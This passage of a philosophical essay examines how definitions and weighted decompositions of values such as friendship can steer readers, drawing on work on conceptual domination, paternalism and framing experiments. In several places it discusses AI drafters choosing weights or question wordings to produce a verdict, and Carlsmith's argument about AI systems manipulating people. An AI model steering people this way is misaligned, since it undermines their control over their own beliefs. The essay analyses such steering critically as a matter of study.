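These disagreements look much like the disagreement about the AI companion. D'Ambrosio argues in *Clouds and conceptual analysis* that the word "manipulation" covers a cloud of closely related definitions, which classify ordinary cases the same way but differ on unusual ones. D'Ambrosio estimates that the literature contains about 20 definitions, and thinks English usage doesn't single out any of them as correct. Philosophers are still adding more. Noggle and Shlomo Cohen each published a book-length account in 2025, according to the Journal of Practical Ethics, which arranged a debate between them.

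If D'Ambrosio is right, we should choose a definition of manipulation by what we need it for. Someone deciding whether to blame a drafter has good reason to ask what the drafter intended. For writing rules for AI systems that draft definitions for many people, Klenk's account may work better, because a system that selects for agreement can mislead readers without anyone intending it.

But people can also choose a definition of manipulation because it gives the result they want. A company that tests drafts on its users would benefit from a definition that requires an intention to deceive, and could get that definition written into an industry code.

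### Definitions that serve their owners

Philosophers who study disputes about concepts often assume that the participants want to find the best view of the concept. In *Conceptual Domination*, Shields calls this the Inquiry Assumption and thinks it often fails. People engage in conceptual domination when they use institutions, or their authority within them, to get a view of a concept widely adopted and enforced because the view serves interests that are irrelevant to inquiry or hinder it.

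Shields opens with the example of an August 2002 memo by Jay Bybee, then an assistant attorney general in the US Department of Justice. According to the memo, physical pain counted as torture only if it was as intense as the pain of a serious injury, such as organ failure. Official policy banned torture, but this definition allowed interrogators to use practices that many people consider torture.

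David Luban later told Congress that the memo had left out a case in which a court upheld law officers' convictions for waterboarding prisoners. He said any lawyer could have found the case in seconds by searching a database for "water torture". He thought the memos read as if someone had started from the desired conclusion and worked backwards.

An omission like this is useful evidence because other people can check it. If the makers of the AI companion published a definition of friendship that never mentioned sacrifice, the omission would raise a similar suspicion. It wouldn't prove much on its own, since someone drafting out of habit could leave out the same thing. Shields thinks we usually have to watch people over time and in several settings, and see how they respond to objections.

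Two people can defend the same definition for different reasons. Shields imagines a scholar and a lobbyist who end up with the same view of free speech, one that suits large companies. The scholar is trying to get the concept right and would change position if the arguments failed. The lobbyist drafts legislation to impose the view and doesn't care whether the arguments succeed. Shields thinks we miss this difference if we describe the lobbyist as merely doing conceptual engineering for bad ends.

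Domination and manipulation can each occur without the other. A company could openly announce its definition of friendship, write it into its platform's rules and give users no say. That would dominate users without deceiving them. The commissioned drafter who misleads a single reader may be manipulating that person without dominating anyone, because no institution enforces the result.

They can also occur together, since people who dominate often pretend to be open to other views. Shields describes a manager who holds meetings to hear employees' ideas and then ignores every idea, but can tell critics that everyone had a say. An AI drafter that invited comments on its components but always found a reason to keep its weights would likewise give readers no real say.

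Leaving people out of defining a term isn't always domination. Molecular biologists can discuss how to define cell death without asking the public, but Shields thinks every voter is entitled to a say when a referendum asks whether marriage includes same-sex couples. Friendship seems closer to marriage than to cell death. The makers of an AI companion know more than most people about how it works, but they have no special authority on what friends owe each other.

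### Steering people for their own good

Sometimes a drafter wants a particular verdict for the reader's sake. Suppose a charity fears that lonely people rely too much on AI companions, and commissions a page on which the companion fails. The charity gains nothing from the page and sincerely believes the verdict is right.

The charity is doing something close to what Kitsik, in *Epistemic paternalism via conceptual engineering*, calls paternalistic cognitive engineering. It has three conditions:

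- Someone deliberately shapes how other people form beliefs, relying on assumptions about how their minds work, and does so in a way those people could reasonably regard as violating their sovereignty over their own beliefs.
- They do not consult the people affected.
- They aim to improve those people's thinking, perhaps as a means to something else.

The appeal to sovereignty keeps the definition from being too broad. Someone who rounds the time to the nearest minute also decides what the listener will believe, for the listener's benefit and without asking, but nobody could reasonably feel invaded by the rounding.

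Kitsik gives the example of a doctor who tells a patient that an operation has a 99% chance of survival, and avoids mentioning the 1% chance of death, to get the patient to agree. Kitsik thinks the patient could reasonably complain about this. The philosopher Neil Levy has argued that such framing does give the patient a reason to agree, because it works as an implicit recommendation from an expert. Kitsik replies that the patient can still object to how much control the doctor took. The doctor could have stated the recommendation openly, with the statistics and the reasoning behind it. Kitsik counts this alternative as available even if it is slower, costs more and works less well.

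The charity could likewise tell readers that it excludes the companion because it thinks friends must be willing to make sacrifices, so readers can reasonably complain if it picks the weights without telling them. Kitsik treats this complaint as a reason against such steering that other reasons may outweigh. For example, courts keep some true but misleading evidence from jurors. Jurors could reasonably see this as an intrusion, but it could still be unreasonable for them to call it unjustified.

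Kitsik's argument depends on the claim that explicit persuasion leaves people more in control than steering does. This is plausible when a doctor persuades a patient, but less clear when an AI system does the persuading, because it can produce far more arguments in a conversation than a human expert can. People may be no better able to resist that many stated reasons than an undisclosed weight.

Shaping people's concepts without any consultation may be objectionable, but people can't avoid having others shape their concepts. Kitsik's later paper, *Epistemic Environmentalism and Autonomy*, gives an example from the philosopher Georgi Gardiner about someone who feels affection for an authority figure. If the word that comes to mind is "true love", they may sacrifice a lot to pursue the relationship. If it is "limerence", they may treat the feeling as a disorder to get over, and if it is "puppy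 love", they may wait for it to pass. The words available to them come mostly from other people and affect what they feel next.

Kitsik defends a right to surroundings that others have not excessively designed to shape our beliefs as they see fit. She says it would be absurd to demand surroundings that never influence our thinking. She understands autonomy as governing one's own beliefs, which is compatible with learning from experts and debating with others. She treats autonomy as a right, an ideal to work towards and a duty.

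She proposes reconciling autonomy with the improvement of concepts through participatory conceptual engineering, in which many people discuss how to improve their shared language. The charity could publish its definition as a proposal and invite people with AI companions to argue about it. Those who took part would then have helped govern the concept that later guides their thinking.

This addresses the complaint about consultation better than the one about influence, because someone still has to write the first draft, and its components and examples may steer the discussion. A private exchange between one reader and a chatbot is also far from broad participation, even if the reader can edit every line.

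### Who has the authority?

Smyth's *The New Philosopher-Kings* argues that good results aren't enough to justify revising other people's concepts. Anyone who wants to revise them must establish authority over the people who use them, which requires connecting the change to reasons those people already have.

Smyth argues against consequentialism about concepts, a view that is tempting if we think of concepts as tools. It holds that a concept is better if it produces more value, and that people who revise concepts should aim to produce better ones in this sense. Smyth objects that a concept is partly made up of someone's mental states or abilities, so changing it means changing part of a person. Smyth compares this to replacing a heart. A patient who would rather keep their own heart than accept a more efficient mechanical one isn't automatically making a mistake, because the heart is theirs.

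The argument counts in particular against the drafter who tests on simulated users. Acceptance by 80% of them may predict what readers will agree to, but it gives readers no reason to agree and gives the drafter no authority. The argument also counts against the charity if its only defence is that lonely people would be better off.

Smyth's requirement may be too strong for some reforms. The people who campaigned for the law to recognise rape within marriage did not need to wait until every husband had a reason to accept the change. Smyth could reply that many husbands did have such reasons, because they cared about their wives, or that wives had authority in the matter too. But requiring the change to relate to "their" reasons doesn't settle whose reasons count when the users of a concept disagree.

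The requirement is easier to meet when a reader asks for help breaking a value into parts. The request gives the drafter some authority to write a breakdown for the reader's purposes, but it does not seem to cover choosing the reader's verdict to serve someone else's purposes.

### If no presentation is neutral

Drafters could argue that they have to choose something, and that even equal weights would put the companion exactly on the pass mark, which is also a verdict. If every page favours some answer, it can seem unfair to blame a drafter for the one theirs favours.

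Defenders of nudges, which are subtle ways of guiding people's choices without removing any options, also argue that some influence is unavoidable. Doctors have to describe an operation in terms of survival or death, and if they mention both, one has to come first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers with the case of Jones, who is on a crowded subway train on the way to a job interview. Passengers can't help bumping into each other, but that doesn't excuse Jones if he deliberately bumps a rival candidate out of the door just as it closes.

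The example shows that an influence isn't acceptable just because some influence is unavoidable. But it differs from drafting in that Jones could have kept still, and the rival would have reached the interview. A drafter who gives up a weight of 0.6 has to use another one, and any weight will either admit the companion or exclude it. Since the drafter can't avoid affecting the verdict, we have to look at why they chose the weight they did.

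A practical way to tell whether a drafter chose a weight for its result is to ask whether they would have kept it if it had led to the opposite verdict. Suppose a drafter chooses 0.6 because it seems to fit their judgments about family and old friends best, then notices that the companion passes. They foresaw the verdict but would have accepted the opposite one for the same reason. The commissioned drafter would have changed the weight. The testing drafter would have changed it too if the opposite verdict had made the page less popular, so that drafter also chose the weight for its result.

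Ignorance and chance only partly help a drafter avoid manipulation. If a drafter tosses a coin to choose between weights of 0.6 and 0.4, nobody can say that they picked the verdict. But a reader who doesn't know about the coin still comes away with a weight that is no better supported than the other. It is in the reader's interest to know that the choice was open, and the drafter can say so, even though one weight has to come first on the page.

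The objection therefore excuses a drafter who influences the verdict out of habit, but not one who chooses an influence for the verdict it produces and lets the reader think that the verdict follows from the concept alone.

### When the drafter can foresee the answer

An AI system that wants to avoid manipulating people could simply ask them what they would count as manipulation. Carlsmith argues that this may not work, in four steps:

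1. People care a great deal, on reflection, about whether AI systems manipulate them, to the point that systematic manipulation of humanity would be an existential catastrophe.
2. Philosophers don't yet understand well which ways of influencing someone are manipulative. Brainwashing is an obvious case, but emotional rhetoric isn't.
3. Highly capable AI systems will constantly face unfamiliar dilemmas about manipulation, because they will be able to predict and control people's responses far better than parents can with children or advertisers with customers.
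4. In many of these cases, the system may be unable to settle the matter by asking.

Carlsmith gives three reasons for the last step. The situation may be too complicated for people to understand, or there may be no time to ask. Explaining the situation may itself raise the question of manipulation, because the system can predict that people would answer A if asked one way and B if asked another.

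For example, suppose a system is deciding whether to give a reader only one definition of friendship. It could ask, "Would it be manipulative to hide the other definitions from you?" It could also ask, "Would you like me to keep this simple and give you the definition most people find helpful?" Both questions describe the same plan. If the system can predict that the reader would object to the plan when asked the first question and welcome it when asked the second, it effectively determines the reader's answer by choosing which question to ask.

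Only some parts of the argument depend on an AI system's ability to predict how people will respond. The third step does, because it rests on the power to predict and control people, and so does the problem of choosing between two ways of asking. Someone who can't predict the responses may still get an answer that depends on the wording, as pollsters often do, but they haven't chosen the wording to get that answer. Even if AI systems were bad at prediction, people could still care about manipulation, philosophers could still fail to understand it, time could still be short, and a situation could still be too complicated to explain.

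Even rough predictions about readers as a group can be enough to steer what they endorse. Suppose the testing drafter's simulations show that 70% of readers would accept its plan under one wording and 40% under the other. If the simulations are roughly right, choosing the first wording gains about 30 acceptances for every 100 readers, though the drafter can't identify those readers. Carlsmith has far more capable systems in mind, but a drafter with ten drafts and a decent simulation already faces a mild version of the problem.

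The problem arises only if the person's answer depends on the wording. Most people would refuse to be brainwashed however someone worded the request, but they probably have no firm view about many of the new ways an AI system could influence them.

Carlsmith concludes that AI systems will need to extend the concept of manipulation themselves, in ways that people would endorse on reflection. He expects advanced systems to be capable of this kind of philosophy, and worries more about whether they will be disposed to do it. But what people endorse on reflection may also depend on where they start. If a system can foresee that one line of questions would lead someone to endorse a strict view of manipulation and another would lead them to a lax one, there may be no single view that they would endorse on reflection.

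If a system can predict that a reader's answer will probably depend on how it asks, it can at least tell the reader so and show them both questions. This could influence them too, and it wouldn't tell them which answer is right, but they would learn that their view was unsettled.

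## Do rival decompositions and other safeguards work?

A drafter can show a reader two definitions as easily as two ways of asking a question. Rival decompositions are two or more decompositions that agree on familiar cases but disagree on disputed ones. For example, one definition of friendship might give what a person gets from the relationship a weight of 0.4, and another a weight of 0.6. Ordinary friends qualify under both and the singer's fan under neither, but the AI companion qualifies only with the 0.6 weight.

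A reader who sees both decompositions learns that familiar friendships don't settle the question. It is harder to say whether the reader then gives a better answer. The best evidence comes from politics, where people usually hear more than one side.

### When frames compete

In *The Structure of Political Argument and the Logic of Issue Framing*, Sniderman and Theriault (2004) objected that most framing experiments give each person only one side. In one of their own experiments, they asked people whether a hate group should be free to hold a rally. When the question mentioned the importance of free speech, 85% were in favour, compared with 45% when it mentioned the risk of violence. People who were given both considerations tended to answer in line with the principles they already held. An experiment on government spending for the poor had a similar result.

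Chong and Druckman (2007), in *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies*, varied the strength and number of competing frames about a plan to manage urban growth and a rally by an extremist group. They classed frames as strong or weak by first asking other people how persuasive each one was. For urban growth, preserving open space was a strong argument in favour, and building a sense of community was a weak one. Two strong frames on opposite sides roughly cancelled out. But a strong frame beat a weak one even when people saw the weak one more often, and a weak frame sometimes made the other side look better.

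This makes rival definitions easy for a drafter to abuse. The makers of the AI companion could publish their preferred definition next to a feeble alternative, such as "a friend is someone you have met in person", and readers might end up more favourable to the companion than if they had seen the preferred one alone. Testing how persuasive each definition is would catch this, but Chong and Druckman warn that a strong frame is not necessarily a good argument, so two equally persuasive definitions could both be poor.

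Competition between frames seems to weaken their effects in general. In *Real, but Limited*, Amsalem and Zoizner combined 138 experiments on political framing and found medium-sized effects on attitudes overall, but small ones in studies where frames competed.

The effect can shrink without people thinking any harder. Suppose a reader sees weights of 0.4 and 0.6 and averages them to get 0.5. The companion's total is then exactly 0.5, which passes only because the drafter wrote that a friendship must "reach" 0.5 instead of "exceed" it. The reader has chosen a moderate weight without forming a view of the companion.

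Group averages can also hide changes in individual answers. If 50 of 100 readers accept the companion with no definition and 50 accept it after reading both rival definitions, the rivals may have had no effect, or they may have changed 20 people's answers in each direction. Sniderman and Theriault's result is more encouraging than an unchanged average because it concerns whether people's answers fit their own principles. But presenting rivals works best for people who have a relevant principle, and many readers have none about how much reciprocity is worth.

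### Timing and conversation

People also need to see rival decompositions together. In *Dynamic Public Opinion* (2010), Chong and Druckman compared people who received opposing messages at the same time with people who received them days or weeks apart. The messages cancelled each other out when people received them together, but most people who received them separately gave more weight to the latest one, because the effect of the earlier one had faded. A reader who studies a strict definition of friendship in March and a lenient one in April may therefore end up with a view close to the lenient one.

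The exceptions were people who evaluated the messages more deliberately as they received them, who held on to their early opinions and gave more weight to the first message. *Counterframing Effects* (2013), also by Chong and Druckman, similarly suggests that a later opposing frame has more influence on people whose opinions are weak. Careful thought can therefore protect people from the influence of the last drafter while leaving them attached to the first framing they received.

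Talking to other people may help. Druckman and Nelson (2003), in *Framing and Deliberation*, observe that participants in framing experiments usually read a single frame and report their opinions without discussing them. They had people read about campaign finance reform and then let some of them talk in small groups. Conversation eliminated the framing effect in groups that included people who had read conflicting frames, but made no difference when everyone had read the same one. A school committee that wants to define harm could easily copy this by giving half its members one draft and half another before they meet. A reader who discusses a draft only with the chatbot that wrote it may not encounter a conflicting frame.

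Most of these experiments set one value against another, such as free speech against safety, whereas rival decompositions offer different versions of the same value. *Value Poaching*, by Nelson, Lecheler and colleagues, comes closer with an experiment on 503 people about extreme anti-immigrant speech. Supporters and opponents of allowing the speech both appealed to free expression and democracy. An opponent might say that such speech frightens immigrants into silence and so reduces free expression. The framing changed people's judgments about whether permitting or banning the speech would uphold these values, and those judgments affected how much of the speech they would tolerate.

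So an argument can keep a value's name and change which policies people think serve it. This is good evidence that rival versions of a value influence people, but weaker evidence that they protect anyone. For example, two camps that define "friendship" differently may each make their followers more confident that the other camp has misunderstood it.

### Seeing both layouts

The financial aid study by Xing and colleagues seems to be evidence against rival decompositions as a safeguard, because the brackets affected people strongly even when they could see both sets.

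In the second experiment, 98 people at the same university saw the two tables of brackets side by side. People whose student number ended in an odd digit filled in the table with five brackets up to $75,000, and the rest filled in the table with five brackets above $75,000. Everyone could therefore see that they got their brackets by chance.

| Share of aid for families on $75,000 or less | Five brackets below | Five brackets above | Gap |
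|---|---|---|---|
| Saw one table | 94.7% | 49.4% | 45.3 points |
| Saw both tables, filled in one | 93.0% | 51.7% | 41.3 points |

The difference between the two gaps was not significant. Xing and colleagues also urge caution in comparing the experiments, because people were randomly assigned to tables within each experiment but not to the experiments themselves.

The result counts against the idea that partition dependence arises because people take the brackets as a hint from whoever wrote them. If that were the reason, the effect should have shrunk once people knew that the last digit of a student number had determined the brackets, but it barely did. A note telling readers that "three lines on what a person gets" is an accident of formatting may therefore do little to change the weights they give.

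But nobody in this experiment filled in both tables. A participant who put 93% in the five lower brackets never had to give a figure for the single line "$75,000 or less" in the other table, and so never saw the contradiction. The second table also only divided the same incomes differently, and included no different answer or reason to give one. The experiment shows that seeing an alternative layout is not enough. We don't know from it whether people would correct themselves if they filled in both tables, saw totals of 93% and 52% for the same families, and had to choose one figure.

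People may be able to resist the influence of how options are grouped if they have a rule to apply. Williams, Zax and colleagues (2020), in *Developmental change in partition dependent resource allocation behavior*, asked 80 adults to help a puppet share 12 food tokens fairly among four kinds of big cat. Two boxes fed one kind each, and a third fed two kinds. An even split by box would put eight tokens in the two single-kind boxes combined, while an even split by kind would put six there. The adults put in 6.16 on average, which was not reliably more than six.

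Williams and colleagues suspected that the arithmetic was too easy, so they repeated the task with five tokens, which don't divide evenly among the animals or the boxes. They expected adults to follow the boxes this time, but the 81 adults again did not. Children followed the boxes, those aged three to six more than older children.

Adults in this task had an obvious standard, the same food for each kind of animal, and could apply it whatever the boxes looked like. Neither the financial aid question nor friendship has such a standard. A reader can set one for friendship by deciding that reciprocity matters more than all the benefits a person gets from it combined, before anyone lists those benefits separately.

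### A procedure for the friendship case

These results suggest a way to use rivals that asks more of the reader than looking at two pages. On the friendship example it could go like this:

1. Before seeing any draft, the reader writes down verdicts on some cases and how sure they are of each. An old friend and a sick friend are friends (sure), a singer's fan is not (sure), and the AI companion probably isn't (unsure). The reader also lists what they think friendship consists of.
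2. The drafter writes at least two decompositions that fit every verdict the reader was sure of. Weights of 0.4 and 0.6 both do.
3. The drafter shows what each rival implies for disputed cases, including ones the reader did not think of. The devoted reader of a dead author's letters has the same scores as the companion, so anyone who accepts a weight of 0.6 has to count the dead author as a friend too.
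4. The reader goes through the rivals again in the opposite order, and with "what a person gets" as one line and then as three. If the verdict on the companion changes, the reader marks it as unsettled.
5. The reader answers two separate questions: whether they accept the definition, and whether they accept the list of relationships it counts as friendships. A "yes" to the first and a "no" to the second sends everyone back to step 2.
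6. A few weeks later, the reader judges the companion and some new cases without the page in front of them.

A reader might like the 0.6 version until step 3 but be unable to accept the dead author. They might then add a requirement that the other party answers, or decide that the companion fails too and choose 0.4. Either way, they learn something from the rival that they would not have learned from a single draft.

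Experiments on competing frames support steps 2 and 3 in a general way, since opposing considerations offset each other when people are presented with them together. The experiments do not show that people revise a definition sensibly when they see what it implies.

Step 1 has indirect support from the students with the pruned fault tree, who did not notice that branches were missing. A list written in advance gives readers something to check a draft against. Step 1 could also do harm, because people who evaluate material deliberately tend to keep their early opinions. It should help if readers also record how sure they are of each verdict, so that they defend the one on the sick friend and treat the one on the companion as a guess.

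For step 4, researchers have shown many times that order and splitting matter, but mostly by giving different versions to different people. Xing and colleagues did not try giving one person both versions and asking for a single answer. The reader might also remember the first answer and repeat it to look consistent.

It makes sense for step 5 to ask about verdicts and principles separately because the two can diverge, as they did in the second trolley study. The delayed questions in step 6 come from the study of Pluto and the dinosaurs. Researchers have used such questions to measure persuasion, but that doesn't show that asking again improves anyone's judgment.

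No published experiment appears to combine all six steps, and doing so takes a lot of work. Two rival decompositions, each in two orders and two layouts, make eight versions, so four disputed cases would need 32 verdicts. A reader with a private question about a chatbot might do only steps 1 and 3. A school or company writing rules for thousands of people has less excuse for skipping steps, and it can divide the versions among several people.

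### Repairing the weights

Other safeguards give the reader only one decomposition and try to remove the bias from the numbers. Counter-anchoring, for example, adds a second starting point that pulls in the opposite direction from the first.

Sun, Kroesen and Rezaei (2025), in *Anchoring Bias in Value Function Elicitation Within Multiattribute Value Theory*, used an experiment with 320 people to study how analysts find out what each level of a component is worth. Levels can differ in worth because, for example, the first bit of reciprocity may matter more than the last. In one common method, the analyst looks for the level whose value is halfway between the worst and the best by proposing a starting point and letting the person adjust it. The starting point changed people's answers and, through them, the options' overall values. Counter-anchoring and avoiding a starting point both reduced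 the effect.

The same thing could decide a case of friendship. Suppose a reader thinks that a little reciprocity counts for a lot, and would put the halfway point at 0.2. The companion's reciprocity of 0.1 is half of that, so it is worth half of 0.5, or 0.25. With a weight of 0.4 on what a person gets, the companion's total is 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.51, and it passes. If the drafter starts the discussion at 0.5 and the reader moves only as far as 0.35, the companion's reciprocity is worth about 0.14. The total falls to about 0.45, and the companion fails. (This assumes that value rises in a straight line up to the halfway point.)

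Sun and colleagues note that people may overcorrect if a counter-anchor is too implausible, and that repeated use makes the procedure more tiring. Removing an external starting point is simpler, but it leaves the starting points people bring themselves, which they tend to find more credible.

A mirrored layout, which splits the other side instead, is the equivalent of a counter-anchor for splitting. The reader whose true weight for "what a person gets" is 0.4 stated 0.575 when that side had three lines and 0.325 when reciprocity had three. The average is 0.45, which is what the same reader would state if neither side were split. Mirroring therefore cancels the effect of the extra lines, but the result is still closer to equal weights than the reader's true weight of 0.4.

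A statistical correction is also meant to remove that. Jacobi and Hobbs proposed their model of insufficient adjustment partly to mitigate the bias, and it can estimate a reader's true weight from the weights stated under two layouts. Here the starting weights differ by 0.5 (0.75 and 0.25) and the stated weights by 0.25, so this reader adjusts halfway from the starting weight to the true one. In the layout that starts at 0.75, the stated weight is 0.575. Half the starting weight is 0.375, and the remaining 0.2 is half the true weight, which must be 0.4.

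The correction is sensitive to small errors, however. If both of the reader's answers were 0.05 too high, the corrected weight would be 0.1 too high, and the companion would land on the pass mark. The correction also fails for people who don't think the way the model assumes. One of the readers who handed out points in tens went from a weight of 0.33 to 0.60 when the drafter split one component. The weight changed more than the starting point did, so the formula has no sensible solution. Finally, the correction assumes that the reader had a weight in mind to begin with.

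Asking readers to judge whole cases as well as weight the components may be more useful. Weber and colleagues found a somewhat smaller splitting bias with methods based on whole options. If a reader is sure that the sick friend is a friend but their weights imply otherwise, they can see the conflict without any statistics. Order and the other examples on the page can influence judgments of whole cases, so these judgments can't replace the weights. But the two methods go wrong for different reasons, so a reader who gets the same verdict from both has somewhat better grounds for it.

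### Telling readers about the drafter's values

A drafter could also be more open about where a decomposition comes from. An AI system might show its users an overview of the values behind its answers, for example that it tends to put a person's wellbeing above loyalty to others. This would help users choose between systems, but it would help less with a particular page. A reader who knows about the tendency still can't tell that the companion passes by a few hundredths of a point, or that a slightly different weight would exclude it. "Sponsored" labels did not significantly reduce a chatbot's persuasiveness, even though they marked the books it was promoting, and a general statement of values is less specific than those labels. A note next to the verdict, like the open drafter's, seems more promising.

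Another proposal is to draft the components from several perspectives, so that the list doesn't depend on one person's blind spots. Suppose each list of the parts of friendship misses half of what matters. Three lists that miss things independently will together miss only an eighth, but if all three have the same blind spots, they will still miss half.

In the RubricBench study, generating more lists of criteria did not close the gap between a model's criteria and people's. Asking one model to write as a nurse, a widower and a teenager may give a similar result. Lists from three actual people would probably differ more. Either way, someone has to merge the lists into one long list. If four of its ten lines describe kinds of comfort because all three perspectives mentioned comfort, the splitting problem returns, and comfort may get extra weight because it has more lines.

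*Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) recommends structured records of what people value. It argues that lists of preferences and unstructured text represent values poorly, because they make it hard to tell a lasting value from a passing wish or to apply a value in a new domain. A structured record could also usefully limit a drafter. If a reader's record states that reciprocity means giving something up, a later draft that counts attentive replies as reciprocity would contradict the record.

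Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) tried a related method with 500 Americans in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* A chatbot interviewed each person about how an AI system should respond to a difficult request, such as one for advice about abortion. It then used the interview to draft a card listing what to pay attention to in that situation. People then compared cards and judged which value was wiser. About 89% said they felt well represented.

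These cards closely resemble AI-drafted decompositions. The 89% is some evidence that people find such a process acceptable, but it doesn't show that the cards recorded values the participants already had. A different interviewer might have drafted a different card that the same person accepted just as readily. Keeping a record also makes mistakes last longer. If a weight in the record came from the drafter's layout, every later system that consults the record will inherit that weight, and the person who signed it may see their signature as proof that they meant it.

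### Who picks the rivals?

In every safeguard that uses rival decompositions, someone has to pick the rivals, and that person frames the choice again. This objection is correct, and simple cases show how much freedom the picker has.

A page of rival definitions can steer readers by how many it lists on each side. Two lenient definitions and one strict one may lead readers to think that most reasonable views include the companion. If people start by giving each definition an equal share, as they seem to with brackets and attributes, the lenient verdict starts with two-thirds of the weight, even if the two lenient definitions differ only in whether they mention advice.

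The drafter could instead report the whole range of weights that fit the reader's firm verdicts. The weight on the component other than reciprocity runs from 0 to about 0.67, and the companion passes from 0.5 upwards, which is a quarter of the range. But the drafter could equally well report the same weights as a ratio of the other component's weight to reciprocity's. That ratio runs from 0 to 2, and the companion passes from 1 upwards, which is half of the range.

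The drafter also chooses which familiar cases to ask about. One case might be two neighbours who always take turns putting out each other's bins and get little else from the arrangement (G = 0.2, R = 0.9). Their total is 0.9 − 0.7w. A reader who is sure that they are not friends needs a weight above about 0.57, and the case of the sick friend limits it to 0.67, so every remaining weight counts the companion as a friend. If the drafter asks about the dead author instead, the weight must be below 0.5, and every remaining weight rules the companion out. If the drafter asks about both, no weight fits, so the reader learns that two components and a weighted average can't capture what they mean by friendship. This third result is the most useful, but a drafter who wants a particular verdict has no reason to produce it.

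There are several ways to take some of this power away from a single drafter:

- Readers can write their own rivals. Nobody else then frames the choice, but readers are limited to what they think of, and people are bad at noticing what is missing.
- Opponents can write one each. The company that sells the companion and the charity that worries about it both have a reason to find the best case for their side. A view that no organisation wants to pay for may go unheard, and the richer side can afford to test more drafts.
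- A group of users can propose and discuss rivals, as in Kitsik's participatory approach. More people have a say, but the problem of the first draft remains.
- A lottery can pick from a large pool. The picker then has no favourites, but the author of the pool might, and the draw may produce two near-copies.
- A fixed rule can say which rivals must appear.

The best starting point for a reader dealing with one AI system seems to be a rule about which decompositions the page shows. For each case the reader is unsure about, the rule could require the most convincing decomposition that includes the case and the most convincing one that excludes it. Both would have to fit every verdict the reader is sure of. Because each side gets only one entry, a drafter can't favor one side by adding near-copies. If nobody can find a decomposition on one side, that suggests the reader's firm verdicts already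 settle the case.

A drafter can still favor one side under the rule, because "most convincing" is a judgment and the drafter can write one entry well and the other badly. Opponents are better at making their own case, so where a definition will bind many people, each side could write its own entry. A private reader can get some of the same benefit by asking a system from a different company for the best case against the first one's verdict, though the two systems may share a blind spot, especially if they learned from similar material. Even with a biased drafter, the rule still improves on a single draft, where the drafter can choose either verdict and the reader may never learn that there was a choice. Under the rule, the reader knows that the question is open and has the other side's components to work with.
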